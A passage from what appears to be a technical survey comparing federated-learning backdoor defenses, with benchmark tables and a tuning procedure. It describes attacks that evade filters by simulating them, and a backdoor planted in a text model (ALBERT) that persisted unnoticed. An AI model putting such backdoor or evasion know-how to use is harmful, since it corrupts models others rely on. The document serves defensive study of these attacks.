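### Krum's $f$ and the trimming fraction

On IID data, raising $f$ does little harm because the honest updates are nearly interchangeable. When honest updates differ, a higher $f$ can also help attackers who work together, because Krum then scores each update on fewer neighbours. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and send identical updates, while every two honest updates are a squared distance $D$ apart. With $f = 2$, Krum selects an attacker if its squared distance from the honest updates is below 1.5$D$. With $f = 3$, the limit rises to 1.67$D$. Both limits grow with $D$, so the same $f$ protects less as clients' data become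 more different.

Multi-Krum needs a second parameter, $q$, the number of updates to average. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu et al., 2023) samples ten clients per round, one of them malicious, and sets $f = 2$ and $q = 4$. Multi-Krum then rejects at least five of the nine honest updates, however well it ranks them. Setting $q = n - f$ would keep eight updates instead of four.

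Repeatedly rejecting the same clients' updates is a sign that a rule's parameters are badly set. If a rule dropped two of ten updates at random each round, it would reject each client about 6 times in 30 rounds. In a run without attackers, a client rejected in 15 or more of the 30 rounds almost certainly has unusual data.

The trimmed mean's $k$ must also be at least the number of attackers in the round. The server discards the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values for every parameter, so with ten clients and $k = 2$, it discards four of the ten values.

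Trimming lowered accuracy on uneven data in experiments by Cao and colleagues, who divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a moderately uneven group split and set $k$ to 20. Without an attack, accuracy was 76%, compared with 84% for plain averaging. A backdoor sent in enlarged updates still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96%. The value of $k$ was correct, and the server trimmed enough values to remove every attacker's, so a high ASR does not show that $k$ is too small. A loss of accuracy without attackers suggests that $k$ is too large, especially if the loss is concentrated in rare classes.

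### The clipping norm

A common way to set the limit $M$ is to train without attackers, measure the length of honest updates, and choose a value at or below the typical length. Ozdayi and colleagues did this for two datasets and found that honest updates had a length of about 6 on IID clothing photographs and 1.5 to 2 on handwritten digits divided by writer, so a limit chosen for one task would not suit the other.

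They then tried three values of the clipping limit $M$ on each dataset, against attackers who knew the limit and trained within it. On the clothing photographs, limits of 6, 4 and 2 all left the ASR at 100% and accuracy above 93%. On the digits, tightening the limit from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 reduced what honest clients contributed and lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.7%, but the ASR stayed above 99%.

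When clients' data differ, their updates also differ in length, so no single limit on length works well for every client. If the server sets the limit at the median, it shortens about half of the updates in every round. Raising the limit enough to leave the longest honest update unchanged also lets every attacker send an update that long. The server should record how much it shortens each client's updates, because an average over all clients can hide the fact that it always halves one client's updates.

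Honest updates became shorter in later rounds on all three datasets that Nguyen and colleagues measured, so a fixed limit also becomes looser during training. An operator who uses clipping alone can reset the limit to the median update length in each round, as FLAME does.

If the server adds noise, the limit and the noise have to be tuned together. In Ozdayi and colleagues' version, the noise is proportional to the limit $M$, so loosening the limit also adds noise. With the noise factor fixed at 0.005, accuracy on the clothing photographs fell from 91.2% at $M = 2$ to 85.7% at $M = 6$.

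### FLTrust's root dataset

FLTrust needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but its operator has to choose the size and class balance of the root dataset. Cao and colleagues varied the size from 50 to 500 examples on handwritten digits and found only slight gains beyond 100. Zhuang and colleagues used 300 on CIFAR-10 to give the defense a better chance. An ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor still had an average attack success rate of 67% on uneven data with VGG19, a large image network, compared with 75% under plain averaging.

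A hundred examples can be too few to cover rare classes, even if the average accuracy looks fine. If a class makes up 1% of the clients' data, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it entirely. The chance falls to 5% with 300 examples and below 1% with 500. If the reference update is trained without that class, the clients who hold it receive low trust.

To study class balance, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class. These are their results for CIFAR-10, where 10% is a balanced dataset:

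| Share of root data from one class | Accuracy without attack | ASR of a backdoor sent in enlarged updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 82% | 2% |
| 40% | 82% | 3% |
| 60% | 79% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes. The ASR in the last two rows looks perfect only because the model has learned nothing useful, so an operator who tuned only for a low ASR would choose the worst setting in the table.

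Imbalance also weakens the defense before training collapses. *XFED* tested untargeted attacks by 20% of clients on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. The attacks' impact rose from 8.83 at a 10% share to 14.82 at 70% and 17.11 at 90%. The symptoms are accuracy that falls even without attackers and honest clients that often get trust scores of zero.

### FLAME's minimum cluster size and noise

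With ten clients per round, FLAME's default minimum cluster size is six. This is easy to reach on IID data, where about nine honest clients resemble one another. But if a round has three attackers and two or more of the seven honest clients are unusual, the cluster must include an attacker or fail to form. If no cluster forms, the server may reject every client or accept every client, depending on the implementation.

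Lowering FLAME's minimum cluster size would let smaller honest groups qualify, but a group of attackers could qualify too, and the server would then need another way to choose between the groups. Dao and colleagues warn that a poorly tuned cluster size can make FLAME classify honest updates as malicious. An operator can check for this by running FLAME without attackers and recording how many clients it admits in each round. If the number is often close to the minimum, or jumps between none and all, the honest updates don't form one dense group.

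The noise factor $\lambda$ comes from a differential privacy formula, $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, in which smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Zhuang and colleagues use a noise parameter of 0.001, which they take from the FLAME paper. If that number is $\lambda$ and $\delta$ is 0.00001, then $\varepsilon$ is about 4,800, but a meaningful guarantee usually needs a single-digit value. In practice, the operator therefore has to find the noise level by experiment rather than rely on the formula.

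Accuracy can drop sharply when a parameter is set just outside its range of good values. In Nguyen and colleagues' test on household network traffic, accuracy under the full defense was 100% with $\sigma = 0.08$ but 87.6% with $\sigma = 0.10$.

The FLAME paper also varied how uneven the clients' data were, using a group split of CIFAR-10. On the most uneven splits, the clustering no longer detected the malicious models, yet the attack success rate stayed at 0%. FLAME set a higher noise level on these splits, and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. This is encouraging, but the test covered a single round near convergence, when one bad round does little damage. The group split also contains no lone minority client, so the result may not hold for one.

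### RLR's vote threshold

Ozdayi and colleagues chose RLR's threshold $\theta$ by trial within their range of $f + 1$ to $n - f$. They used 4 on the IID clothing photographs and 7 on the digits divided by writer, where a round had about 34 clients, about three of them malicious.

Ozdayi and colleagues also tried training with plain averaging first and switching RLR on near convergence, to remove an existing backdoor. With $\theta = 7$ on the digits, the ASR fell from 99% to 2% but then climbed back to 45%. With $\theta = 8$ it ended at 1.4%, and accuracy was 93.4%, about five points below plain averaging. Chance is one likely reason the backdoor returned at $\theta = 7$. If 30 honest clients vote at random on a parameter that matters little to them, the two sides typically differ by five or six votes, and three attackers can often push the total past 7.

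A high threshold can reduce accuracy. With 40 clients and IID data, Ozdayi and colleagues raised $\theta$ from 12 to 20 as the share of malicious clients rose from 20% to 40%. The attack success rate stayed at 0%, but accuracy fell from 89.6% to 82.5%, while accuracy with plain averaging stayed near 93%.

The upper limit of $n - f$ is also too high if attackers vote strategically. When all honest clients agree and all attackers vote the other way, the total is only $n - 2f$. With 40 clients, 16 of them malicious, the total is 8, so at $\theta = 20$ the attackers could reverse the update to any parameter. A threshold that is safe in both directions must lie between $f + 1$ and $n - 2f$, which is possible only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. The safe range is narrower if honest clients disagree.

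Zhuang and colleagues used $\theta = 4$ with ten clients per round on both kinds of data. With VGG19 under an ordinary backdoor attack, RLR's accuracy was 3 points below plain averaging on IID data and almost 12 points below on uneven data. RLR also gave almost no protection on uneven data, where the average ASR was 74% with it and 75% without it. The most direct sign of a poorly chosen threshold is the share of parameters that RLR reverses when nobody attacks. Zhuang and colleagues found that RLR reversed many parameters even on IID data, so the operator should compare this share across thresholds instead of expecting it to be zero.

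### A tuning procedure

The following order separates the cost to honest clients from the protection against attackers:

1. Build the most uneven split that the system is likely to face, with at least one minority client whose data no other client has. Use the same number of clients per round as the real system.
2. Train with plain averaging and no attackers. Record accuracy per class and the lengths of the updates.
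3. Decide how much accuracy the defense may cost, overall and for the rarest class.
4. Train with the defense and no attackers, trying several settings. Record how often the server rejects or shortens each client's update, and discard the settings that cost too much.
5. Add attacks, including rounds with more attackers than expected, and choose the remaining setting that resists them best.
6. Fix the setting and test it once, on new random splits and on attacks that played no part in step 5.

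Step 6 matters because a setting can work against one trigger and fail against another. On the clothing photographs, Ozdayi and colleagues combined a clipping limit of 4 with a noise factor of 0.005 and tested this defense against four trigger patterns. The ASR was 34% for a square, 50% for an Apple logo, 95% for a copyright sign and 99% for a plus sign. Accuracy was about 89% each time. An operator who tuned and tested only on the square would greatly overestimate the defense.

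The final test should also include an attacker who knows the chosen setting. Zhuang and colleagues' attack poisons only the few layers that carry the backdoor. The attacker simulates the server's filter, using honest models trained on data from the clients it controls, and poisons fewer layers until the update passes. With VGG19 on CIFAR-10 data split unevenly across clients, Multi-Krum held an ordinary backdoor to an average ASR of 8%, but this attack reached 76% against the same settings. Against FLAME, the figures were 8% and 61%. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar reversal in a system where each client keeps part of the model private. Multi-Krum stopped the basic attack, but a version that constrained its updates reached an ASR of 71%.

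### What the server cannot know

The procedure's simulation needs two inputs that a real server lacks. The first is the number of attackers. An operator can assume an upper limit on the share of clients that are malicious, based on who the clients are, and use the sampling calculation to find an $f$ that is at least as large as the number of attackers in most rounds. If the assumed share is wrong, $f$ will be wrong too, and the server can't reliably detect the error from the updates.

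The clients' label shares are also unknown, so the simulated split is a guess. The server could ask clients to report their label counts, but malicious clients can lie and honest ones may consider the counts private. Tuning on several splits and keeping a setting that works on all of them is safer than finding the best setting for one. Conformal calibration, a statistical way to set a rejection threshold from examples known to be honest, has the same limitation, because those examples must resemble the real clients.

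Once the system is running, the operator can measure accuracy and count rejections, but cannot measure the false positive rate without knowing which clients are malicious, or the ASR without knowing the trigger. If the server starts to reject more updates than it did in the simulation, the cause may be an attack or a new group of honest clients with unusual data. Loosening the rule would be right if the clients are honest but dangerous if there is an attack, so the operator needs outside evidence, such as a check of the rejected clients' identity, before changing the setting.

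Even measurements from live clients can be skewed, because attackers may already be among them. If 10% of clients are malicious, they can send very long updates to control the 95th percentile of update lengths, and therefore any clipping limit $M$ based on it. The median, which FLAME uses, is a safer basis for $M$, even though clipping there shortens more honest updates.

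## How the rules compare in a common benchmark

*BackFed* tests many rules with the same splits, attacks and schedule. Its main test uses CIFAR-10 with a Dir(0.5) split and 100 clients, 10 of which take part in each round. A second test uses FEMNIST with 3,550 clients, 30 per round. In both, 10% of clients are malicious and the attack lasts 300 rounds.

The figures below come from the 2025 version. Dao and colleagues presented a revised version at ICLR 2026, and its abstract also reports that several popular methods perform worse under standard conditions than earlier papers claimed.

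### Many ordinary updates or one enlarged update

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. The multi-shot figure is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Rule | Multi-shot ASR | Rounds above 50% after the attack | Single-shot ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 263 | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 6 | 49.8% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0% | 70 | 23.3% |
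| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 20 | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0 | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 30 | 100.0% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 97 | 0.0% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 127 | 0.0% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 12.2% | not reported | not reported |

Krum is the best rule against the multi-shot attack and one of the worst against the single-shot attack. The trimmed mean shows the opposite pattern. Someone who tested only one attack would probably choose the wrong rule for the other.

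Norm clipping shrinks enlarged updates but hardly changes ordinary-sized ones. In the multi-shot attack, about one malicious client takes part in each round, so the model receives some 300 malicious updates almost unaltered.

The trimmed mean stops the single-shot attack because the server discards extreme values, and an enlarged update has extreme values for most parameters. A malicious update of ordinary size has few extreme values. Dao and colleagues say this is why trimming fails against the multi-shot attack, but it does not explain why trimming does worse than plain averaging.

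A likely reason is that trimming also discards honest values that work against the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor needs one parameter to rise, and ten clients send updates for it. The attacker sends +0.3, seven honest clients send 0, another sends +0.4, and the last, whose data strongly contradict the backdoor, sends −1.2. The plain mean is −0.05, so the model moves away from the backdoor. If the server trims one value from each end, it discards −1.2 and +0.4. The mean of the remaining values is about +0.04, so the model moves towards the backdoor. Such lopsided values are more common when clients' data differ. The geometric median has a similar weakness because it gives distant updates less weight.

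The server's learning rate may also explain part of the gap, since a higher rate makes a backdoor stronger during an attack but shorter-lived afterwards. The trimmed mean, both medians and FoolsGold fit this pattern, with higher peaks and shorter lifespans than plain averaging. The paper does not list which rules use the benchmark's standard rate of 0.1. If plain averaging used 0.1 and the trimmed mean applied its result in full, the comparison would exaggerate the harm from trimming. But the learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because trimming also did worse than averaging on FEMNIST, at 85.6% against 65.2%, where the two lifespans were almost equal.

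### Why Krum and FLAME gave such different results

Krum resists the multi-shot attack because it uses only one update per round and seldom selects a malicious one, whereas plain averaging includes a small contribution from every attacker. But if Krum does select a malicious update, no other updates dilute it, so one wrong choice can install the backdoor in a single-shot attack.

It is less clear why Krum made that wrong choice. Dao and colleagues suggest that Krum selects the enlarged updates because they are close to each other, though far from the honest ones. But with ten updates and $f = 2$, Krum scores each update by its distance to its six nearest neighbours, so a distant group would need at least seven members to keep honest updates out of its scores. Seven attackers out of ten would also control the trimmed mean, yet its ASR was only 0.8%.

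The paper doesn't give Krum's $f$ or the number of attackers in that round. Krum also stopped the single-shot attack on handwritten characters, holding the attack's ASR to 0.6%. The 75.8% ASR on CIFAR-10 is a good reason to test Krum against enlarged updates, but it doesn't show that Krum generally fails against them.

FLAME did worse than plain averaging because it mostly rejected the wrong clients. In rounds with at least one attacker, only 4.1% of the clients it rejected were malicious (its precision), and it rejected only 11.5% of the attackers (its recall). About 15% of the updates in these rounds were malicious, so rejecting clients at random would have given a precision of about 15%. These figures imply that FLAME rejected about four of the eight or nine honest clients in such a round. This raised the malicious share of the remaining updates from about 15% to about 23%, and FLAME's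 clipping and noise did not make up for it.

RLR's results are unstable, although it appears to do well against both attacks. Under the multi-shot attack, its ASR averaged 11.3% in the last 30 rounds of the attack but was above 50% for 97 rounds after the attack ended. The high ASR may come from damage to the model itself, since RLR's accuracy was only 27.9% in a run without attackers. A model that gives most images the attacker's label will have a high ASR even if it contains no backdoor.

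FoolsGold probably fails because the malicious clients in *BackFed* have separate datasets. Honest clients that share a main class can look more alike than the attackers do, and FoolsGold then reduces the weight of the honest ones.

### Optimised triggers

Nearly every rule failed against A3FL and IBA. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of a multi-shot attack.

| Rule | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | IBA, CIFAR-10 | A3FL, FEMNIST | IBA, FEMNIST |
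| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 96.9% | 100.0% | 60.1% | 97.6% |
| Median | 98.9% | 100.0% | 53.7% | 99.8% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 99.4% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| Krum | 31.9% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 100.0% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| RLR | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% |
| Norm clipping | 90.0% | 100.0% | 64.7% | 98.0% |

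Krum and RLR gave some protection against A3FL, and only RLR reduced IBA's success. Dao and colleagues suggest that RLR weakens the link between the attacker's label and the features that the trigger exploits, because it reverses changes that clients disagree on. RLR was unstable on CIFAR-10, so this explanation is hard to judge from these figures. The FEMNIST result is more convincing, because RLR's highest ASR under A3FL was only 0.3% there.

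Better filtering might not stop backdoors with optimised triggers. Multi-Krum rejected 83% of malicious updates in the fixed-trigger test on CIFAR-10, which brought the ASR down to 12.2%. It rejected 82% in the IBA test, but the ASR was still 100%. The paper's text says that detection falls to near-random levels under optimised triggers, but its figures for Multi-Krum contradict this. An optimised trigger can exploit features the model learned from honest data, so a few poisoned updates may be enough to make it fully effective.

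The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 can reach 60% before any poisoning begins, so RLR's rates of 64.5% and 60.8% could mean that it stopped the poisoned updates from raising the rate. Testing this would require optimising a trigger against a model trained with RLR and no attackers.

### Rare inputs and natural differences between clients

On FEMNIST, Krum almost completely stopped the fixed-trigger attack, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.2%, compared with 65.2% for plain averaging. Against the edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs as its trigger, Krum's ASR was 96.5%, slightly higher than plain averaging's 91.6%. The other rules in the first group also had ASRs between 88% and 97% against this attack, except RLR, which had an ASR of 0.0%.

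Multi-Krum's reliance on distance badly misled the server in the edge-case test on FEMNIST, where it rejected only 2.1% of the malicious updates. About a tenth of the updates were malicious, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 10% of them. The attackers' updates must have looked more typical than those of many honest writers. The seven-client example illustrated the same confusion between attackers and minority clients, but in this test the differences between clients were natural.

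Detectors that worked on one dataset often failed on the other, even with the same fixed trigger:

| Detector | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Precision, FEMNIST | Recall, FEMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 93.7% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 29.5% | 42.7% |
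| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.6% | 21.4% |

DeepSight examines the clients' models for signs of a well-trained backdoor before grouping them. It caught about a tenth of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and almost all of them on FEMNIST, whereas Multi-Krum did better on CIFAR-10 than on FEMNIST. The two tests differ in the model, the number of clients per round and the kind of variation between clients, so it is impossible to tell which of these caused the reversal. CIFAR-10 results alone are therefore not enough to choose a detector.

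Krum can still work where Multi-Krum ranks the clients poorly, because it only needs the best-ranked update to be honest. Multi-Krum keeps about 27 of the 30 updates on FEMNIST, so it has to rank nearly all the attackers at the bottom.

### Splitting the trigger

Most rules look better against the distributed trigger, which the malicious clients learn in fragments, but this attack was also weaker to begin with and so easier to stop. On CIFAR-10, norm clipping had an ASR of 9.5% against the distributed trigger and 48.9% against the fixed one. Under plain averaging, the distributed trigger's ASR was only 37.8%.

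Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, explain why earlier studies had found the distributed attack stronger. Those studies compared several attackers, each with a fragment of the trigger, with a single attacker with the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. With the number of attackers fixed, splitting the trigger changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Splitting strengthened the attack when the fragments sat in the corners of the image, but not when they were close together as in the original attack. The aggregation rules they tested filtered split and whole triggers about equally well.

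*BackFed* uses the same number of malicious clients and the same total number of trigger pixels for both attacks, so its comparison avoids the flaw Lian and colleagues describe. But it measures only the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues found that a model trained on fragments usually responds to a single fragment too, and the best single fragment achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success. A tester checking whether a defense has removed the backdoor should therefore try the fragments separately.

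### FLTrust and other missing comparisons

Multi-Krum's results in *BackFed* are a best case because the rule is given the number of attackers, which a real server would not know. The tables give one value for each combination of rule and attack, without showing how much results vary between runs, so small differences between rules may be due to chance.

Dao and colleagues leave FLTrust out of their results because they assume the server has no clean data. That assumption makes sense for a phone app whose operator has promised not to collect data. But a hospital consortium that could agree on a small shared dataset cannot use the benchmark to decide whether FLTrust would be worth the effort.

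Dao and colleagues name FLPoison, a 2025 benchmark by Heyi Zhang and others, as the most comparable alternative to BackFed. FLPoison covers other poisoning attacks as well as backdoors, so it suits an operator worried about both. It trains the simulated clients one after another, and with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10 it took more than seven times as long as BackFed.

In their *FedBAP* paper, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did include FLTrust. They used 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, sampled ten per round and trained for 200 rounds. These are their average ASRs over the last 20 rounds for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. The layer attack, by Zhuang and colleagues, poisons only the layers that carry the backdoor.

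| Rule | Fixed trigger | Layer attack | A3FL | Accuracy, fixed trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 97.9% | 91.3% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Krum | 1.3% | 94.0% | 10.4% | 44.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.1% | 20.5% | 99.7% | 78.8% |
| FLTrust | 88.6% | 29.3% | 100.0% | 77.9% |
| RLR | 70.3% | 3.6% | 97.6% | 79.6% |
| FLAME | 93.4% | 95.6% | 100.0% | 78.0% |

FLTrust gave little protection against the fixed trigger and none against A3FL, probably because the attackers also train on the main task, so their updates keep much of their weight in the aggregate, as in the seven-client example. The layer attack was much less successful against FLTrust than against plain averaging, but its success rate was still 29%, which is far from safe.

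These results change with the network. With VGG-19, FLTrust held the fixed trigger to 8.7% and the layer attack to 6.0%, compared with 60.2% and 85.1% under plain averaging, but A3FL still reached 100%. Zhuang and colleagues reported 67% for a fixed trigger with the same rule and network. Because FLTrust's results vary so widely, its performance in one set-up is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

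In both comparisons, Krum was strong against a repeated fixed trigger and FLAME did little against it on CIFAR-10. But the ASR under RLR was 11.3% in one and 70.3% in the other. Multi-Krum also did much worse in the FedBAP comparison, so its result under Dao and colleagues' favourable conditions may not transfer. Krum's accuracy in that comparison was only 44%, so its model would be of little use even without a backdoor.

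The FedBAP figures warrant caution. Yan and colleagues propose a rival defense, in which honest clients train against artificial triggers, and they report that it had the highest accuracy and an ASR below 3% in all nine tests. None of the three attacks specifically targets that defense. In a further test with more malicious clients, they also raised the defense's strength setting for the two more advanced attacks, which a server could do only if it knew what kind of attack to expect.

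The results table also contains errors. In four cells the highest ASR equals the accuracy, and in one of these, for FLTrust on a 100-class dataset, the highest ASR is below the average ASR, which is impossible. The averages look more reliable, but someone choosing a rule should want to see them reproduced.

It is also unclear how much the clients' data differed. Yan and colleagues set a parameter $h$ to 0.9 and describe 1.0 as IID, which would make the data nearly IID. But they cite a group split for dividing the images, in which 0.9 normally sends 90% of each class to one group of clients, making the data very uneven. Krum's low accuracy fits the second reading better.

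### Beyond image classification

The strongest evidence for Krum outside image classification comes from *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026). It simulated four airlines training a model to predict from sensor readings how long an engine will last and to warn when it is close to failure. Two airlines had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with either of two types.

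The attacker altered 30% of its training examples by setting the last reading of a temperature sensor far below normal and labelling the engine healthy. Under plain averaging, the same false reading then suppressed 94.9% of the warnings that engine records should have triggered, while the prediction error on unaltered data hardly changed. The share of warnings suppressed, or attack success rate (ASR), was 49.8% with the trimmed mean and 6.4% with Krum, averaged over five runs.

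Trimming helped here, although it had made the attack stronger in BackFed. Several differences between the settings could matter. Here there were only four clients, all of them took part in every round, and trimming removed the highest and lowest of the four values for each parameter. Averaging the remaining two gives the median, so the two rules produced identical results.

Four clients are also too few for Krum's guarantee, which needs at least five when $f = 1$. With four clients, each update's score is its distance to the nearest other update. The two clients whose updates are closest to each other always tie for the best score, and Krum has no basis for choosing between them. Mitra and colleagues repeated the test with six clients, where the ASR was 45.8% under plain averaging and 3.4% under Krum. On a harder dataset with four clients, the figures were 99.9% and 16.1%. Krum's advantage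 held in all three settings, but none of them included an optimised trigger or an attacker who shaped its update to get past Krum.

Liu's *Bkd-FedGNN* is a backdoor benchmark for models that work on graphs, such as molecules or networks of linked documents. It includes more than 8,000 tests on 13 datasets and varies 13 factors, including the data distribution, the number of attackers, and the size and position of the trigger. These factors describe the attack and the data, so they help more with designing a test than with choosing a rule.

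For text, Dao and colleagues tested a model-replacement attack on next-word prediction with Reddit comments and on fine-tuning ALBERT, a small transformer language model, to tell positive tweets from negative ones. With 10% of clients malicious and all their examples poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterward. ALBERT's ordinary accuracy fell by about three percentage points when the attack began and then recovered, so an operator who checked accuracy later would have seen no sign of the attack.

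Dao and colleagues do not compare robust rules on either text task. The rankings from CIFAR-10 did not hold even for handwritten characters, so an operator who plans to let clients fine-tune a language model would have to test the rules against both single-shot and multi-shot attacks.

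## What happens as client data become more different

The CIFAR-10 tests in *BackFed* used a single split, Dir(0.5), so they show which rules fail there but not how much of the failure comes from differences between clients. Measuring that requires keeping the attack the same and changing only the split. The studies that did this found that uneven labels make malicious clients much harder to filter out, but their results conflict on how well FLAME works in that setting.

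### Nine defenses on increasingly uneven data

Ye and colleagues tested nine defenses that try to identify malicious clients before the server combines the updates. They used five image datasets and LOAN, a set of loan applications in which each client is a US state. By default, the server picked 25 of 100 clients per round, and 30% of the clients were malicious. Each malicious client poisoned 20% of its data, using a distributed trigger. A defense counted as successful if the attack success rate (ASR) was below 20% and main-task accuracy was no more than three points lower than under plain averaging.

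Besides IID data, the experiments covered clients with two or three classes each, Dirichlet splits (Dir(0.1) and Dir(0.5)), images with added noise, and unequal quantities of data. The table shows where each defense failed, mainly on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | What it examines | Where it failed | ASR when it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | Angles between clients' models | Dir(0.1) | 91.87% |
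| FreqFed | Distances between updates converted to frequencies | Dir(0.1) | 93.45% |
| FLDetector | Each update against a prediction from earlier rounds | Dir(0.1) | 96.3% |
| FLShield | Loss on each class, measured on clean examples | Dir(0.1) and two classes per client | Above 93% |
| FoolsGold | Similarity between clients' last layers | All uneven label splits | Above 92% |
| CrowdGuard | Hidden-layer outputs, measured by other clients | All non-IID splits except added noise | Above 90% |
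| FL-Defender | Last layers, compared with the median | All non-IID splits | Above 95% with uneven labels |
| Multi-metrics | Several distances between updates | Most non-IID splits | Mostly above 90% |
| FLTrust | Each update against the server's own | Throughout the non-IID splits | Above 92% |

FLAME did well at Dir(0.5) because enough honest clients still formed one group. At Dir(0.1), the honest clients were so spread out that they overlapped with the malicious ones.

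FLTrust usually caught only 45% to 55% of the attackers. Ye and colleagues found that a defense generally needs to catch more than 95% to succeed. With 25 clients per round, seven or eight are malicious on average, so a defense that catches 95% of them misses about one attacker every three rounds, while one that catches 50% misses nearly four every round.

Uneven labels undermine nearly all of these defenses, even though the defenses examine very different things. The last layer of a network depends heavily on which labels the client holds, so FoolsGold and FL-Defender confuse differences in labels with differences between honest and malicious clients. An honest model trained on two of ten classes has a high loss on the other eight, which FLShield treats as a sign of a backdoor. FLDetector predicts every client's next update from a single estimate of how the shared model responds to change,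 and that estimate fits individual clients poorly when their data differ.

The low score for FLTrust needs more support before it can be generalized. Lyu, Wang and colleagues tested FLTrust against the same kind of attack in *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025). On CIFAR-10 with five kinds of non-IID data, it held the distributed trigger to between 8.6% and 17.6%. Their tests used ten clients per round, 20% of them malicious, and a larger network. Differences in the root dataset could also explain part of the gap.

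### Which differences do the most harm

Uneven labels did the most harm in Ye and colleagues' tests, and the harm grew as the labels became more uneven. Adding a different amount of noise to each client's images barely changed the results from those on IID data. Unequal quantities mainly hurt FLAME, FreqFed and CrowdGuard. With few examples, an honest client overfits and so looks unusual, while a malicious client learns the backdoor less thoroughly and so looks more ordinary.

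Lyu and colleagues also found that noise mattered least. Their results for the distributed trigger on CIFAR-10 show how two similar defenses react to each kind of difference:

| Split | FLAME | FreqFed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IID | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Added noise | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| Group split | 8.9% | 11.0% |
| Dir(0.3) | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Two classes per client | 18.8% | 71.7% |
| Unequal quantities | 19.2% | 71.4% |

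An operator whose clients hold similar labels but very different amounts of data therefore shouldn't assume that a clustering defense is safe.

Ye and colleagues' two tests of feature differences are too limited to show that such differences are harmless, and they themselves call the tests far from sufficient. One test used noise, which blurs every client's images in the same way, whereas two hospitals' scanners may produce images that differ in many ways at once. The other used the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, where most defenses also succeeded, but Ye and colleagues assigned several writers to each client. If they used all of the roughly 3,500 writers, each of the 100 clients would have pooled about 35 styles. In *BackFed*, where each client is one writer, Krum stopped the fixed trigger but gave no protection against the edge-case attack.

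Defenses had more difficulty when clients' data differed in more than one way. On LOAN, where states differ in both the number and the nature of their applications, only FL-Defender and FoolsGold succeeded, which is nearly the reverse of the CIFAR-10 ranking. The states have similar label shares, so the last layer is again a useful place to look for a backdoor.

Some failures had little to do with how the data were split among clients. On CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images and more variety, the defenses failed in almost every case, and FLShield failed even on IID data. Failures on CIFAR-10 also became more common with larger networks. Honest clients' training can diverge on a difficult task even when their data are alike, so an operator should run the IID case as a control before attributing a failure to differences between clients' data.

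The attacker's settings also matter. When malicious clients poisoned more of their data or trained for longer, the ASR generally fell because their updates became easier to recognise. With two classes per client, FLAME failed when malicious clients made one pass over their data per round, but succeeded when they made three, six or nine. The main tests used three passes, so FLAME's success on that split depended on a setting that the attacker controls.

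### One class per client

Ye and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which every honest client held images of a single class. The attackers used an edge-case attack, assigning a label of their choice to rare images unlike any in the honest clients' data. Honest clients and attackers therefore behaved in similar ways, each teaching the model a single label for a narrow set of images.

Only FoolsGold stopped the attack. It looks for clients that resemble one another, and the attackers all drew their images from the same source. The signals that FLDetector and FLShield use were reversed. Malicious clients appeared more consistent and more accurate than honest ones because the shared model had learned little from the scattered honest clients and a lot from the attackers.

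The proportions in this test probably contributed to that reversal. Each round had about 17 honest clients for ten classes, or fewer than two per class on average, while seven or eight attackers trained on similar images. The attackers were the largest group of clients with similar data, although they were a minority overall.

FoolsGold's success is fragile because attackers can easily make their updates less similar. Ye and colleagues suggest that attackers could add random noise to the updates or train under a constraint that reduces their similarity. Giving each attacker different data may be enough. FoolsGold failed in Ye and colleagues' tests with the distributed trigger and uneven labels, where the attackers' own label shares differed, and in *BackFed*, where malicious clients have separate datasets.

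### Does every defense have a breaking point?

Ye and colleagues conclude from this extreme case that every defense "necessarily" has a failure boundary, a degree of difference between clients' data beyond which it stops working. They looked for this boundary by testing three of the better defenses on splits from Dir(1.0) to Dir(0.1) and from ten classes per client down to one. On CIFAR-10, FLAME failed once α fell below about 0.4. With a fixed number of classes per client, it failed only when each client had one class.

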